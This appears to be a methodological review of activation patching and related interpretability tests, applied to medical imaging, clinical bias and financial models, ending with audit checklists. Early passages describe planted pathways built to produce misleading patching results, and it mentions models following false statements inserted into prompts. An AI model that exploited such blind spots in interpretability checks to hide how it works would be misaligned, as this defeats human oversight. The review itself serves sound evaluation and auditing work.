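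On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", measuring how far a patched state lies from ordinary ones failed to flag misleading successes. Two distance measures from earlier work had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 at identifying successes that came through a planted pathway. Guessing would score 0.5, so the patched states behind these successes tended to be closer to ordinary states than those behind genuine successes.

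Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each patch while keeping every neuron in later layers within its range from ordinary runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for the answer then shrank sharply, the patch had depended on abnormal activity. When a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, this check had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. When all neurons stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal, the AUROC was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

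They then applied the check to models without planted pathways. In every model and task, at most 0.8% of successful patches of the standard kinds depended on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring only about failures that the check can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the check caught 80–94% of the wrong-route successes that involved out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only abnormal combinations.

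Learned directions deserve more suspicion than whole-state patches. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the "he" or "she" task in models with detectable planted pathways, 81–100% of its successes came mainly through those pathways. This figure doesn't show how common the problem is, because the pathways were built to be easy to exploit. But an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B, also showed a hint of the problem. When DAS was barred from the main directions at a site in that model, it still sometimes changed a verb from singular to plural or back, and 49 of those 154 successes depended on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen call these 49 cases candidates, since nothing in an unmodified model can confirm them. A developer who finds a "severity" direction with DAS should run the check before citing that direction as evidence.

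### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even if every patch acts through the network's usual pathways, the results may fit more than one account of what the network computes. Suppose a clinic repeats two blood tests whenever exactly one of them is positive. A program can compute this rule, called XOR, in at least two ways. It can check that at least one test is positive and that they aren't both positive. It can also check whether only the first is positive or only the second is.

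| First test | Second test | At least one | Both | Only first | Only second | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | No | No | No | No | No |
| + | − | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| − | + | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| + | + | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The programs always give the same answer on whether to repeat the tests, but their intermediate steps differ. Looking inside a network may not reveal which program it runs, because a neuron's activation can be interpreted in more than one way. For example, if the activation equals the number of positive tests, it means "at least one" with a cutoff of 0.5 and "both" with a cutoff of 1.5.

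Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers without the rest of the network. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 consistent ways. They also took two programs for XOR and searched for neurons that behaved like the programs' intermediate steps under patching. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each program, so patching could not determine which program the network ran.

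Unlike the instability of circuits under resampling, this problem wouldn't be reduced by more data of the same kind, because every one of these explanations already fits perfectly.

The raw counts somewhat overstate the problem. Adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, so many of the 85 are probably close relatives. XOR also has only four basic inputs, which rule out few explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Language models are larger and trained on far more varied data,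 and nobody can list all their circuits, so it is unclear which effect is stronger in them.

Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want it for predicting or controlling the model. The developer's claim about symptoms is a modest explanation of this kind, since it can be true under many different circuits. To support the more ambitious claim that the model first estimates the risk of a heart attack and then compares it with a threshold, she would have to rule out other programs that give the same labels.

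### A causal component without a stable meaning

A component can also affect the answer without representing exactly what its label suggests. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms and past tenses. They presented each relation as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each prompt included solved examples, such as "hot → cold".

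Researchers looked for the attention heads that cause a model to apply a relation, such as antonymy. They scrambled the examples in the prompt, restored one head's average clean activation at a time, and measured the change in the right answer's probability. They then added up the outputs of the strongest heads to get a vector that should represent the relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, the antonym vectors from open questions and from multiple-choice questions were nearly perpendicular. The vectors grouped by question format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 between prompts of the same format, whatever the relation.

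Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format. In all four models they tested, none of the top five heads by this measure was among the top five causal heads.

Adding the vectors to a run on a new prompt revealed the difference. The prompt mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". The table gives the token whose probability rose most in Llama 3.1 70B and the rise in percentage points.

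| Source of the antonym vector | Causal heads | Format-stable heads |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | Start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The causal heads carry information about the relation. Within one format, their outputs differ between relations, and when Opiełka and colleagues copied activations between formats, they identified some of the same heads. A more accurate label for these heads would be "antonym in a multiple-choice question". It is less clear whether the model uses the format-stable heads. Patching gave no evidence that it does, but Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads could be a backup circuit, which patching one head at a time might miss.

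In a triage model, an attention head that seems to represent a dangerous complaint in full sentences might represent something else in a form filled in by a nurse. The developer could test this directly by copying the head's activation from a run on a sentence into a run on a form. If the patch no longer changes the label, she should limit her claim to full sentences.

### What a patching claim assumes

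In May 2026, Lin and Liu argued that researchers who make causal claims from patching should list the assumptions behind them. They name three for activation patching:

- **Complete coverage:** the patched components include every pathway that matters. Backup heads and unpatched positions violate this.
- **No dormant routes:** the patch doesn't activate pathways that are normally silent.
- **A suitable measure:** the output measure captures the property in the claim. A shift in the logit for "urgent" may not capture what a hospital means by urgency if the model also writes advice to the patient.

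Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed these assumptions partially, and four didn't state them. Five presented a performance score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person classified them, so the counts don't estimate how common these practices are.

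A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but this is weak evidence because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. They also often disagreed on whether a paper had partially disclosed its assumptions. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved these disagreements, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for assumptions. Under the stricter rule, activation patching did best, with two of its seven papers avoiding this substitution.

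They borrow their proposal from economics, and one objection is that researchers can study a neural network far more exactly than an economy. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know a network's causal structure completely, down to each parameter. If replacing a head's activation with a stated value lowers the logit difference by 0.8 on a given description, the replacement caused the fall. Researchers can establish this without any of the three assumptions.

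The objection is correct for claims this narrow. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a similar distinction, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If changing a layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can claim that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new attempts to get around the model's refusals.

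The developer's sentences go beyond the narrow claim because they are about symptoms and sex, not activations. To conclude that "the model relies on symptoms" from "overwriting these heads changed the label", she has to assume that the heads represent symptoms and that the patch changed the label through a route the model ordinarily uses. Whether the patch covered every copy of the symptom information matters less, since one such route is enough to establish reliance. Complete coverage is most important for her claim that the model doesn't rely on sex, because even an exact intervention can show no effect on all 500 descriptions if it leaves one copy of the patient's sex intact.

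## What have these tests found in medical and financial models?

The developer's claim about the patient's sex has a close counterpart in published research. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, looked for where a language model represents whether a patient is a man or a woman. They knew of no earlier work that applied mechanistic interpretability to healthcare tasks. Since then, a few groups have tested models that answer questions about medical images. There has been less work on finance, and it has used general-purpose models rather than a lender's own.

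### A patient's sex at layer 18

Ahsan and colleagues asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write vignettes, short descriptions of an imaginary patient with a named disease. They ran ten prompts 100 times each, producing 1,000 vignettes per disease. Women made up 94% of the patients in the vignettes about multiple sclerosis and 98% in those about sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. American studies put the real shares at about 76% and 64%.

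To find where the model settles the patient's sex, they ran it on the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved each MLP block's output at the word "Male". They then copied one layer's output into the same layer of a vignette run, at one token at a time. If $p$ is the probability of "Male" before the patch and $p_*$ the probability after it, the score is

$$\frac{p_* - p}{1 - p}$$

A patch that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.55 scores 0.5. The average score across six diseases that the model assigned mostly to women was highest at the last token of the disease's name in layer 18.

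Ahsan and colleagues then generated another 1,000 vignettes per disease with the patch in place. Copying the activation without scaling it did not change the patients' sex, but multiplying it by two or more made every patient male.

The scaling weakens the claim considerably. An unscaled patch inserts a value that the model computes for "Male", which is the kind of replacement a test of reliance calls for, and that patch failed to change the patient's sex. Perhaps layer 18 adds only part of the model's representation of the patient's sex, so the other layers still make the output a woman unless the signal from layer 18 is doubled. Or the doubled activation may be off-distribution and change the answer through a dormant route. We can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right. It shows that a strong enough intervention at layer 18 is sufficient to change the patient's sex, but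 not that the model relies on this site during normal operation.

The patched vignettes were about as predictable to a second language model as the originals, so the patch had not garbled the text. But a patch that works through a dormant pathway can also produce fluent text, so this check doesn't show which pathway the patch used. A more useful control would insert the doubled activation of an irrelevant word at the same place.

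An appendix contains better evidence. Ahsan and colleagues took the activation from a vignette prompt about preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, and inserted it into a prompt about colon cancer. The share of women rose from 8% to 96% without any scaling. Because the two prompts differed only in the disease, this is a proper substitution. However, the activation probably also carries other things the model associates with preeclampsia, including pregnancy, and the patient's sex could follow from that.

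The reverse experiment used an activation from "prostate cancer", which again had to be scaled. The same activation also worked outside medicine, on sentences such as "The nurse was fired because", which Vig and colleagues had written for their study of GPT-2. Ahsan and colleagues used 20 sentences to choose a scaling factor of five, then tested 26 others. The pronoun changed from female to male in all but one. However, multiplying an activation by five takes it even further from its ordinary values than doubling it does.

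### Race, depression and diagnosis

Race was harder to locate than sex. In OLMo's vignettes, 74% of hepatitis B patients were Asian and 69% of sarcoidosis patients were Black, compared with about 21% and 38% of American adults with these diseases. Patches affected race at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20, but a patch at one layer, even scaled up, changed race less than it had changed sex. Patching up to eleven neighbouring layers together worked best, but that is about a third of the network, so the result gives little information about where the model represents race.

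Ahsan and colleagues also tested two clinical decisions. These bear more directly on reliance than the vignettes do, because the model generates the patient's sex in a vignette, whereas a triage model is given it and may or may not use it. For the first decision, they took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced words such as "she" and "female" with "patient", and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. They assigned a sex by patching the layer 18 residual stream at the last token of the prompt with a doubled activation from "Male" or "Female". For race, they did the same at layer 20.

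| Comparison | Difference after patching | Difference when the prompt states it |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men judged at risk | 3.5 points (± 2.2) | 3.6 points |
| Black minus white patients judged at risk | 8.25 points (± 5.8) | 4.3 points |

The figures after patching are averages over four wordings of the question. Patching the patient's sex gave nearly the same result as stating it, which makes it less likely that the patch created the bias. For race, the patched difference was almost twice as large and varied a lot between wordings. When Ahsan and colleagues asked the model to state the patient's sex or race, it named the intended sex about 95% of the time and the intended race about 78% of the time. One of their sample prompts still contains "year old woman", so they may not have removed every sign of the patient's sex.

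This patch also differs from the one in the vignettes because it replaces the whole residual stream at the end of the prompt, whereas the vignette patch replaces an MLP output at the name of a disease. The results on depression therefore don't confirm that sex affects clinical judgements through the MLP block at layer 18.

For the second decision, the model listed possible diagnoses for a teaching case. The position of the right diagnosis in the list differed by an average of 0.24 places between men and women, and by 0.08 between Black and white patients. Both differences were statistically significant over 500 lists. But Ahsan and colleagues used only one case for sex and one for race, so the effects could be quite different for other patients.

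### One latent and 158 changed answers

Medical models can also change their answer when someone rephrases a question. The benchmark *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) pairs 26,850 questions about chest X-rays with 92,856 paraphrases. Depending on the model, between 3% and 37% of the paraphrases produced a different answer.

To look for a cause, Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 pairs in which MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, answered "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other. A sparse autoencoder split the model's activations at layer 17 into 16,384 latents. Latent 3818 was consistently among those that changed most between the two wordings. They ran the model on each paraphrase and removed the change in this latent along its decoder direction, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

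On average, the patch closed 44.8% of the gap in the logit difference between "yes" and "no", with a 95% interval of 40.1% to 49.5%. The median was 41.2%, so a few extreme ratios don't explain the average. The patch restored the original answer in 23 cases. In the other 135, the remaining differences between the two wordings were enough to keep the changed answer.

The 44.8% may be somewhat too high, because Sadanandan and Behzadan chose the latent using the same 158 pairs on which they measured its effect. It also applies only to cases in which the model had contradicted itself, not to paraphrases in general.

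As a control, they applied the patch to 158 pairs whose answer had stayed the same, and the logit difference moved by only 0.03. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the patch removes only the change in the latent between the two wordings. If the latent barely changed, the patch does almost nothing, whatever the latent's role in the model.

A more informative experiment compared these latents with others. It set latents to zero on every question, instead of patching them between two wordings, and counted how often rephrasing changed the answer.

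| Latents set to zero | Questions with a changed answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| 3818 | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| 11042, the control | 15.4% | 78.1% |

The control latent had nearly the same average activation as latent 3818 but no relation to changed answers, so switching off just any strongly active latent does not have this effect. Choosing latents by how well they predicted a changed answer did not help much either. Setting the next five best predictors to zero together lowered the rate only to 14.1%. Other latents matter too. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that intervening on each of the five latents that changed most between wordings, including 3818, reduced changed answers by 18–31%.

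A March follow-up, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), makes it less clear what the latent represents. According to *PSF-Med*, the latent responds to formal wording, and its value is between 0 and 50 for questions of the form "Does this show X?" In the follow-up, its value is 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?", and the paper proposes that the latent distinguishes questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out. That explanation doesn't fit the follow-up's main example either, since the latent's value is 0 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and 268 for "Is pleural fluid present?", although both questions ask whether fluid is present.

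The follow-up demonstrates patching on this one pair. The logit difference was 8.75 for the first wording and −0.625 for the second. Removing the change in latent 3818 raised the second figure to 2.0, closing 28% of the gap, and restored the "yes". Doing the same with ten random latents closed 8% of the gap on average. It is unclear why the effect was even that large, since those latents had barely changed between the two wordings.

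Both papers also report the figure 23 of 158, but it measures different things on different question sets. In *PSF-Med*, the patch reversed 23 of 158 changed answers. In the follow-up, the unpatched model changed its answer on 23 of 158 ordinary test questions.

Sadanandan and Behzadan then tried to fix the problem by training a small set of added weights. This reduced the average difference between wordings by 80% when the weights were in layers 15 to 19, around the latent, and by 86% when they were in layers 0 to 10. As Hase and colleagues found when editing facts, the layer where a test detects an effect isn't necessarily the best layer to change.

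### Do heatmaps show what the answer depends on?

A model can be consistent because its answers don't depend on the image. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the larger MedGemma 27B still gave the same answer to 85% of questions. Developers often respond to this concern with an attention heatmap, which highlights the parts of the image the model attended to most. The explanation looks convincing if the highlighted area is over the heart.

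In July 2026, *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared such heatmaps with the effect of hiding parts of the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each X-ray into a grid, with 256 squares for most models, then covered one square at a time with grey and measured how much the logit difference fell. Unlike activation patching, this intervenes on the input, so it shows which parts of the image affect the answer but not which internal states carry that information.

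They then checked whether the squares with the most attention also mattered most, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree and 0 if they are unrelated. On PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays, the correlation was −0.10 for MedGemma 4B, between −0.05 and −0.17 for its fine-tuned versions, and −0.12 for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL. In these models, the squares with the most attention tended, if anything, to matter slightly less. LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a correlation of +0.14, but its answers stayed the same 99.1% of the time without the image, so the image had almost no effect for the heatmap to match.

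The study also compared attention heatmaps with boxes that radiologists had drawn around the abnormality in 637 X-rays. A heatmap that shows the medical evidence should overlap more with the true box than with a random one. For MedGemma 4B, the overlap score was 0.037 for the true box, 0.042 for the same box moved elsewhere, and about 0.05 for boxes placed at random.

As a positive control, Sadanandan and Behzadan tested two older image classifiers trained on chest X-rays. They report that these passed where the language models failed, but the contrast is less sharp than that suggests. On 643 images with outlined abnormalities, one classifier's heatmap had its brightest point inside the outline 37.5% of the time. A heatmap of one fine-tuned MedGemma's attention, weighted by its gradient, did so 39.7% of the time. They give correlations with covered squares only for the language models, so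 the classifiers don't show that a good heatmap would have passed that part of the test.

Covering one square at a time can also miss evidence. An enlarged heart extends over many squares, and if any one of them is enough for the model to make the diagnosis, covering a single square doesn't change the result. Removing one of two redundant components has the same problem.

When the test was repeated on 300 questions about X-rays from Vietnam, the correlation for the three MedGemma models changed from negative to about +0.06. This was still too weak for a heatmap to be useful, but attention no longer tended to fall on unimportant squares.

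Results for CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, differed even more between the two collections. The model doesn't expose the attention that a heatmap needs, so Sadanandan and Behzadan covered the radiologist's whole box and compared the effect with covering a random region of the same size. On the Vietnamese images, covering the box lowered the logit difference by 0.57 more than covering the random region. On the Spanish images, the extra effect was 0.04, and the 95% interval included zero. Someone who tested only the Vietnamese images would have concluded that the model relies on the abnormality.

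### Misleading text and missing evidence

In *CRAFT* (September 2026), Zhu, Zeng and colleagues traced two failures of medical vision-language models to particular attention heads. In one, the model answers correctly from the image but changes its answer when the prompt contains a false statement. In the other, the model gives a diagnosis instead of answering "unknown" when the decisive part of the image is hidden.

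Zhu and colleagues produced the first failure by adding a templated sentence that asserted the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. They then copied activations from the run without this sentence into the run with it, one layer at a time, to find the layers where copying reduced the sentence's influence. Within those layers, they set single heads to almost zero and selected those whose removal weakened the false sentence's influence but did little harm on ordinary prompts. For the second failure, they blacked out the relevant region of the image and looked for heads whose removal made "unknown" more likely.

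In Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model with 36 layers, the heads behind the first failure were in layers 12 to 22 and those behind the second were in layers 31 to 35. Zhu and colleagues chose the heads using 70% of the cases and measured their effects on the remaining 30%. They also removed the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison.

| Test | No heads removed | Random heads removed | Chosen heads removed |
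|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B follows false text placed before the question | 44.6% | 40.8% | 14.4% |
| Hulu-Med 4B follows false text placed just before the answer | 98.2% | 98.7% | 70.3% |
| InternVL3.5 4B follows false text placed just before the answer | 60.6% | 77.7% | 19.4% |
| Hulu-Med 4B answers "unknown" when the region is hidden | 37.9% | 45.5% | 65.2% |
| InternVL3.5 4B answers "unknown" when the region is hidden | 22.6% | 16.1% | 32.3% |

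This is fairly strong evidence that the chosen heads contribute to the failures. Removing as few as six of Hulu-Med 4B's 1,152 heads had a large effect on new cases, while removing random heads didn't. The effect was also in the expected direction in all five models and on several sets of questions, including two that contain only text. But the heads are not the whole mechanism, since Hulu-Med 4B still followed the false sentence 70% of the time when it came just before the answer.

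Some of these numbers call for caution. The percentages for InternVL3.5 in the last row are consistent with a test set of only 31 images, in which "unknown" answers rose from 7 to 10. Zhu and colleagues write that they kept only cases in which the false sentence changed the answer. The unmodified models should then have followed that sentence every time, but on one dataset their rates range from 10.6% to 98.2%, so the filter can't have covered every condition.

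They also report that removing the heads behind the first failure left accuracy on ordinary prompts virtually unchanged. The measure they cite counts right answers that became wrong, but they define it on prompts that contain the false sentence. They do give a direct figure for the heads behind the second failure, whose removal lowered accuracy on intact images by less than 2.1 points.

Zhu and colleagues' search could have missed some important heads because of the kind of compensation that McGrath and colleagues measured, but this wouldn't undermine the effects that the search did find.

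### Early experiments in finance

In October 2024, Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan, three researchers at the American lender Discover, published the earliest of the financial studies, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They used GPT-2 small, which was then five years old. They were interested in compliance work, such as recognising complaints that point to illegal discrimination in lending.

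The clean prompt describes James, who has a credit score of 600 and qualifies for $80,000, and Mary, who has the same income and a score of 800 but qualifies for only $40,000. The question is whether this is a gender-based fair lending violation. In the corrupted prompt, Joe replaces Mary, so both borrowers are men and the answer should be "No". The four prompt pairs differed only in the first man's name.

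GPT-2 small could barely do the task. The logit difference between "Yes" and "No" averaged 0.09 on the clean prompts and −0.12 on the corrupted ones. If these were the only possible answers, "Yes" would have a probability of about 52% in the first case and 47% in the second. Recovery scores are unstable because the two average logit differences are only about 0.2 apart.

Golgoon and colleagues found that restoring heads 10.2, 10.7 and 11.3 moved the answer towards "Yes", while restoring 9.6 and 10.6 moved it towards "No". These heads probably have little to do with fair lending. Head 10.7 also belongs to the circuit for John and Mary, and the lending prompts repeat people's names as well. The experiment is best read as a demonstration of the method. Golgoon and colleagues call it a first step and recommend finding prompts with larger logit differences.

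Tatsat and Shater (2025), working at the British bank Barclays, reviewed interpretability methods for finance in *Beyond the Black Box*. They listed possible uses in credit scoring, fraud detection and trading, but wrote that the methods "are not yet widely known or implemented in real-world financial systems". As far as they knew, their paper was the first to apply mechanistic interpretability in finance, although the Discover study had appeared the year before.

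They also ran a small patching experiment on GPT-2 small with eight prompts, such as "If a company's revenue grows steadily, its stock price will likely". They call it attribution patching, but they describe the steps of ordinary activation patching. In their example, the clean prompt ends in "increase" and the corrupted one in "decrease". Both prompts say the same thing about revenue, so patching between them can't show which heads use that information. A better corrupted prompt would say that revenue shrinks.

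Many financial decisions depend on tables rather than text. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that reads a table of solved examples together with a new row and predicts the missing value in that row. A lender could in principle give it past loans and a new applicant, but they used no financial data. The target is $a \cdot b + c$ in one of their two artificial datasets and the square of the sum of 50 columns in the other.

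Gupta and colleagues corrupted the inputs by shifting the values in some columns. Restoring the whole residual stream then recovered about 100% of the prediction at every layer. The method guarantees this result, as it did when Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched every position, so the result doesn't support Gupta and colleagues' interpretation that the information is distributed throughout the network.

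Removing single attention heads gave more informative results. Each of the model's 18 layers has three heads, numbered 0 to 2. On the first dataset, removing head 2 in layer 0 changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as removing any other head. On the second dataset, removing head 2 in layer 16 had the largest effect, 0.074 standard deviations. Gupta and colleagues describe this as one head whose most important layer changes with the difficulty of the task.

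But heads with the same number in different layers are separate components with their own weights, so the similar size of the two effects may be a coincidence. There is stronger evidence that head 2 in layer 0 matters for both tasks, because removing it also had a large effect, of 0.066, on the second dataset.

Some patches made the corrupted prediction worse. On the second dataset, restoring head 1 in layer 17 gave a recovery score of −25.5%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that by this depth the clean activation no longer fits the rest of the corrupted computation. They also acknowledge that two artificial datasets are too few to establish what any head does in general. A lender could not learn from these results whether TabPFN relies on a feature such as an applicant's age.

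### Claims, experts and repeat tests

The studies differ most in what they set out to test and in how far they checked the result.

| Study | Claim it tested | Who chose the change | Repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahsan and colleagues | A middle MLP layer represents the patient's sex | The researchers | Other diseases and tasks, same model |
| *PSF-Med* | One latent contributes to changed answers | GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and another model screened them | Setting the latent to zero, on Spanish X-rays |
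| *Attention Without Grounding* | Heatmaps show what the answer depends on | The researchers, with radiologists' boxes for comparison | Vietnamese X-rays |
| Zhu and colleagues | Separate heads cause two failures | The researchers, with regions marked in the dataset | Several models and datasets |
| Golgoon and colleagues | Certain heads help to recognise unfair lending | The researchers; company lawyers commented on the paper | None |
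| Tatsat and Shater | Certain heads drive financial predictions | The researchers | None |
| Gupta and colleagues | Heads in TabPFN have different roles | The researchers | A second artificial dataset |

None of these studies tested a developer's claim about a product. The study of heatmaps comes closest, because people do present heatmaps as explanations of a model's answer. The test on depression risk most resembles the triage developer's claim about sex, and it found a small effect where she would want none. But Ahsan and colleagues were looking for a bias, and none of the studies tested whether a model stayed below a limit set in advance.

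Medical experts had little part in designing the corrupted inputs. They contributed most to the study of heatmaps, where a radiologist's box determined which part of the image to cover for CheXagent. Their judgment also matters for paraphrases like those in *PSF-Med*. One pair replaces "pneumothorax" with "a collapsed lung", and another replaces "atelectasis" with "lung collapse". The replacements are nearly identical, but in pneumothorax air has leaked into the space around the lung, while in atelectasis part of the lung itself has lost its air. A model that changes its answer when "lung collapse" replaces "atelectasis" may be responding to a real ambiguity, and a radiologist would probably have rejected the pair. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that human review would strengthen the benchmark.

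Results often changed when researchers repeated a test elsewhere. Setting latent 3818 to zero reduced answer changes by 31% on the American X-rays but by 20% on the Spanish ones. Nobody has repeated the patching experiment itself on a second hospital's images. The correlation between attention and importance changed sign, CheXagent's reliance on the abnormality was clear in only one of two collections, and TabPFN's most important head was in a different layer on each dataset. Zhu and colleagues' result was the most stable, because removing the chosen heads reduced the influence of false text in every model and dataset they tried, though by very different amounts.

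## What should be checked before a claim is trusted in high-stakes use?

Researchers developed activation patching mainly on sentences of ten or twenty words, such as those about John and Mary. In these sentences, one word determines the answer, almost any first name can replace another, and any reader of English can tell whether the altered version makes sense. Patient records and loan applications differ in all these respects, so a method that works on short sentences needs to be tested again on them before a hospital or lender relies on it.

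### From short sentences to real records

A hospital note can run to 2,000 tokens. Restoring the residual stream at every position in each of 28 layers would take 56,000 runs for one pair of notes, compared with 560 for a 20-token description. A researcher will therefore probably patch positions in groups or skip some. The note may also reveal the patient's sex in dozens of places, so the researcher can easily leave one unpatched and wrongly conclude that sex has no effect.

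Features also occur together in real records. Men and women in a hospital's files differ on average in their jobs, medication and smoking history. A direction fitted to the difference between the two groups will also capture some of these other differences, so patching it changes more than sex.

Some details can stand in for a protected trait. Even if a lender deletes the applicant's sex from every application, the model may infer it from a first name or an employer, and then there is no single word to swap in a test. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 examiners at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau were checking credit models with more than 1,000 variables for such stand-ins.

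An average can hide what happens in rare cases. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard warning that if 5% of notes document a condition, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case. Average patching effects have the same weakness. Suppose replacing the representation of sex shifts the logit difference by 3.0 in the 1% of patients who have a torn aorta and does nothing in the rest. The average shift is 0.03, which looks like no effect.

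### When changing the sex changes the medicine

Young and Matthews left pregnancy and prostate complaints out of their triage pairs because swapping the patient's sex makes no sense for them. Cases are harder to judge when both versions make sense but mean different things. In a 25-year-old woman, but not in a man, lower abdominal pain and faintness could be signs of an ectopic pregnancy, which can cause fatal bleeding. If a triage model rates the woman as more urgent, the higher rating is probably correct.

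The developer's claim that her model does not rely on sex is therefore one that a good model should fail for some patients. She needs clinicians to sort the pairs before anyone runs the model:

| Description | What changing "man" to "woman" does | What to require of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Age 58, crushing chest pain for an hour | Leaves the urgency the same | The same label for both |
| Age 25, lower abdominal pain, feels faint | Adds a dangerous possible diagnosis | At least as much urgency for the woman |
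| Age 70, unable to pass urine since prostate surgery | Makes the description implausible | Nothing; leave the pair out |

Only pairs of the type in the top row test the claim, and deciding which pairs belong there takes judgment. Lan and colleagues mention that heart attacks can present atypically in women, so a vague complaint such as nausea and fatigue may call for different reasoning for a woman than for a man of the same age. A researcher without medical training would probably accept swapping the patient's sex in such a case as harmless.

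### An audit that fails on the measure

Lan and colleagues work through an audit of an imagined study that closely resembles the triage example. In the study, a model labels short patient descriptions as urgent if they show signs of a heart attack. The study's researchers use activation patching and conclude that specific components perform the reasoning that flags high-risk patients. Auditors then review the evidence.

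| What the auditors check | What they find |
|---|---|
| Target behaviour | They can define it precisely |
| Model version, code, seeds and test set | They can fix all of them, so any difference on a rerun means something |
| Corrupted descriptions | Realistic phrases replace the key symptoms, and the grammar survives |
| Effect of the corruption | Correct "urgent" labels drop measurably |
| Location of the effects | Patches work where the study reports them |
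| Baselines | The corrupted run does worse than the clean one, and patching seems to repair it |
| Reproduction on new prompts and seeds | Effects are about the same size |
| Output measure | The study used only the probability of "urgent" |

The study fails the check in the last row. When the auditors recompute the results with the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several components that had looked important have a negligible or negative effect. Patching them had raised the probability of "urgent" by shifting the output distribution in incidental ways. The auditors decide that nobody should use the study for clinical decisions until its researchers repeat it with logit-based or KL divergence measures fixed in advance.

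Rerunning the experiment could not have caught this error, because the same unsuitable measure would give the same number. The signs can reverse only because the model can output words other than the two labels, as in the earlier example with three possible answers.

The imagined claim would have needed more support even with a good measure. The auditors only examine patches that restore clean activations, so they can't tell whether the model needs those components in an ordinary run. Saying that components "perform the reasoning" is also a much stronger claim than saying that they carry information about symptoms.

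Lan and colleagues also give ten general steps for auditing a patching study:

1. Define the behaviour and the hypotheses.
2. Collect the model version, code, prompts, random seeds and measures.
3. Check the prompts for relevance and the test set for leakage.
4. Confirm that the corrupted inputs resemble ordinary ones and change the output.
5. Check that the measure fits the hypothesis.
6. Check that the patched parts match the causal claim.
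7. Record the clean and corrupted results before patching.
8. Reproduce some of the patches.
9. Repeat the analysis with other measures, corruptions, seeds and sets of prompts.
10. Review the causal interpretation, look for redundant components and ones with negative effects, and write down the limitations.

Checking the measure is the fifth step here, before the reproduction, but the last step in the worked example. Checking it earlier is better because recomputing a score takes far less work than rerunning a study.

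Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. An audit can miss problems its steps don't cover, so a pass should raise confidence in a study but not be treated as proof. They also say that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. Their example of an audit finding an error is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often real auditors would find one or whether two teams would reach the same verdict. Peer review doesn't guarantee agreement either. Lan and colleagues describe two reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a small network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right.

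### What the hospital should add

None of the ten steps requires a medical expert. For the triage model, two clinicians could sort each pair independently, without seeing the model's answers, and the developer could report separately the pairs on which they disagree. The clinicians should also look for hints that give the answer away. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a sepsis test in which the record already mentions antibiotics. A triage note that ends "transferred to the cardiac unit" has the same flaw, because the model can answer "urgent" without using the symptoms.

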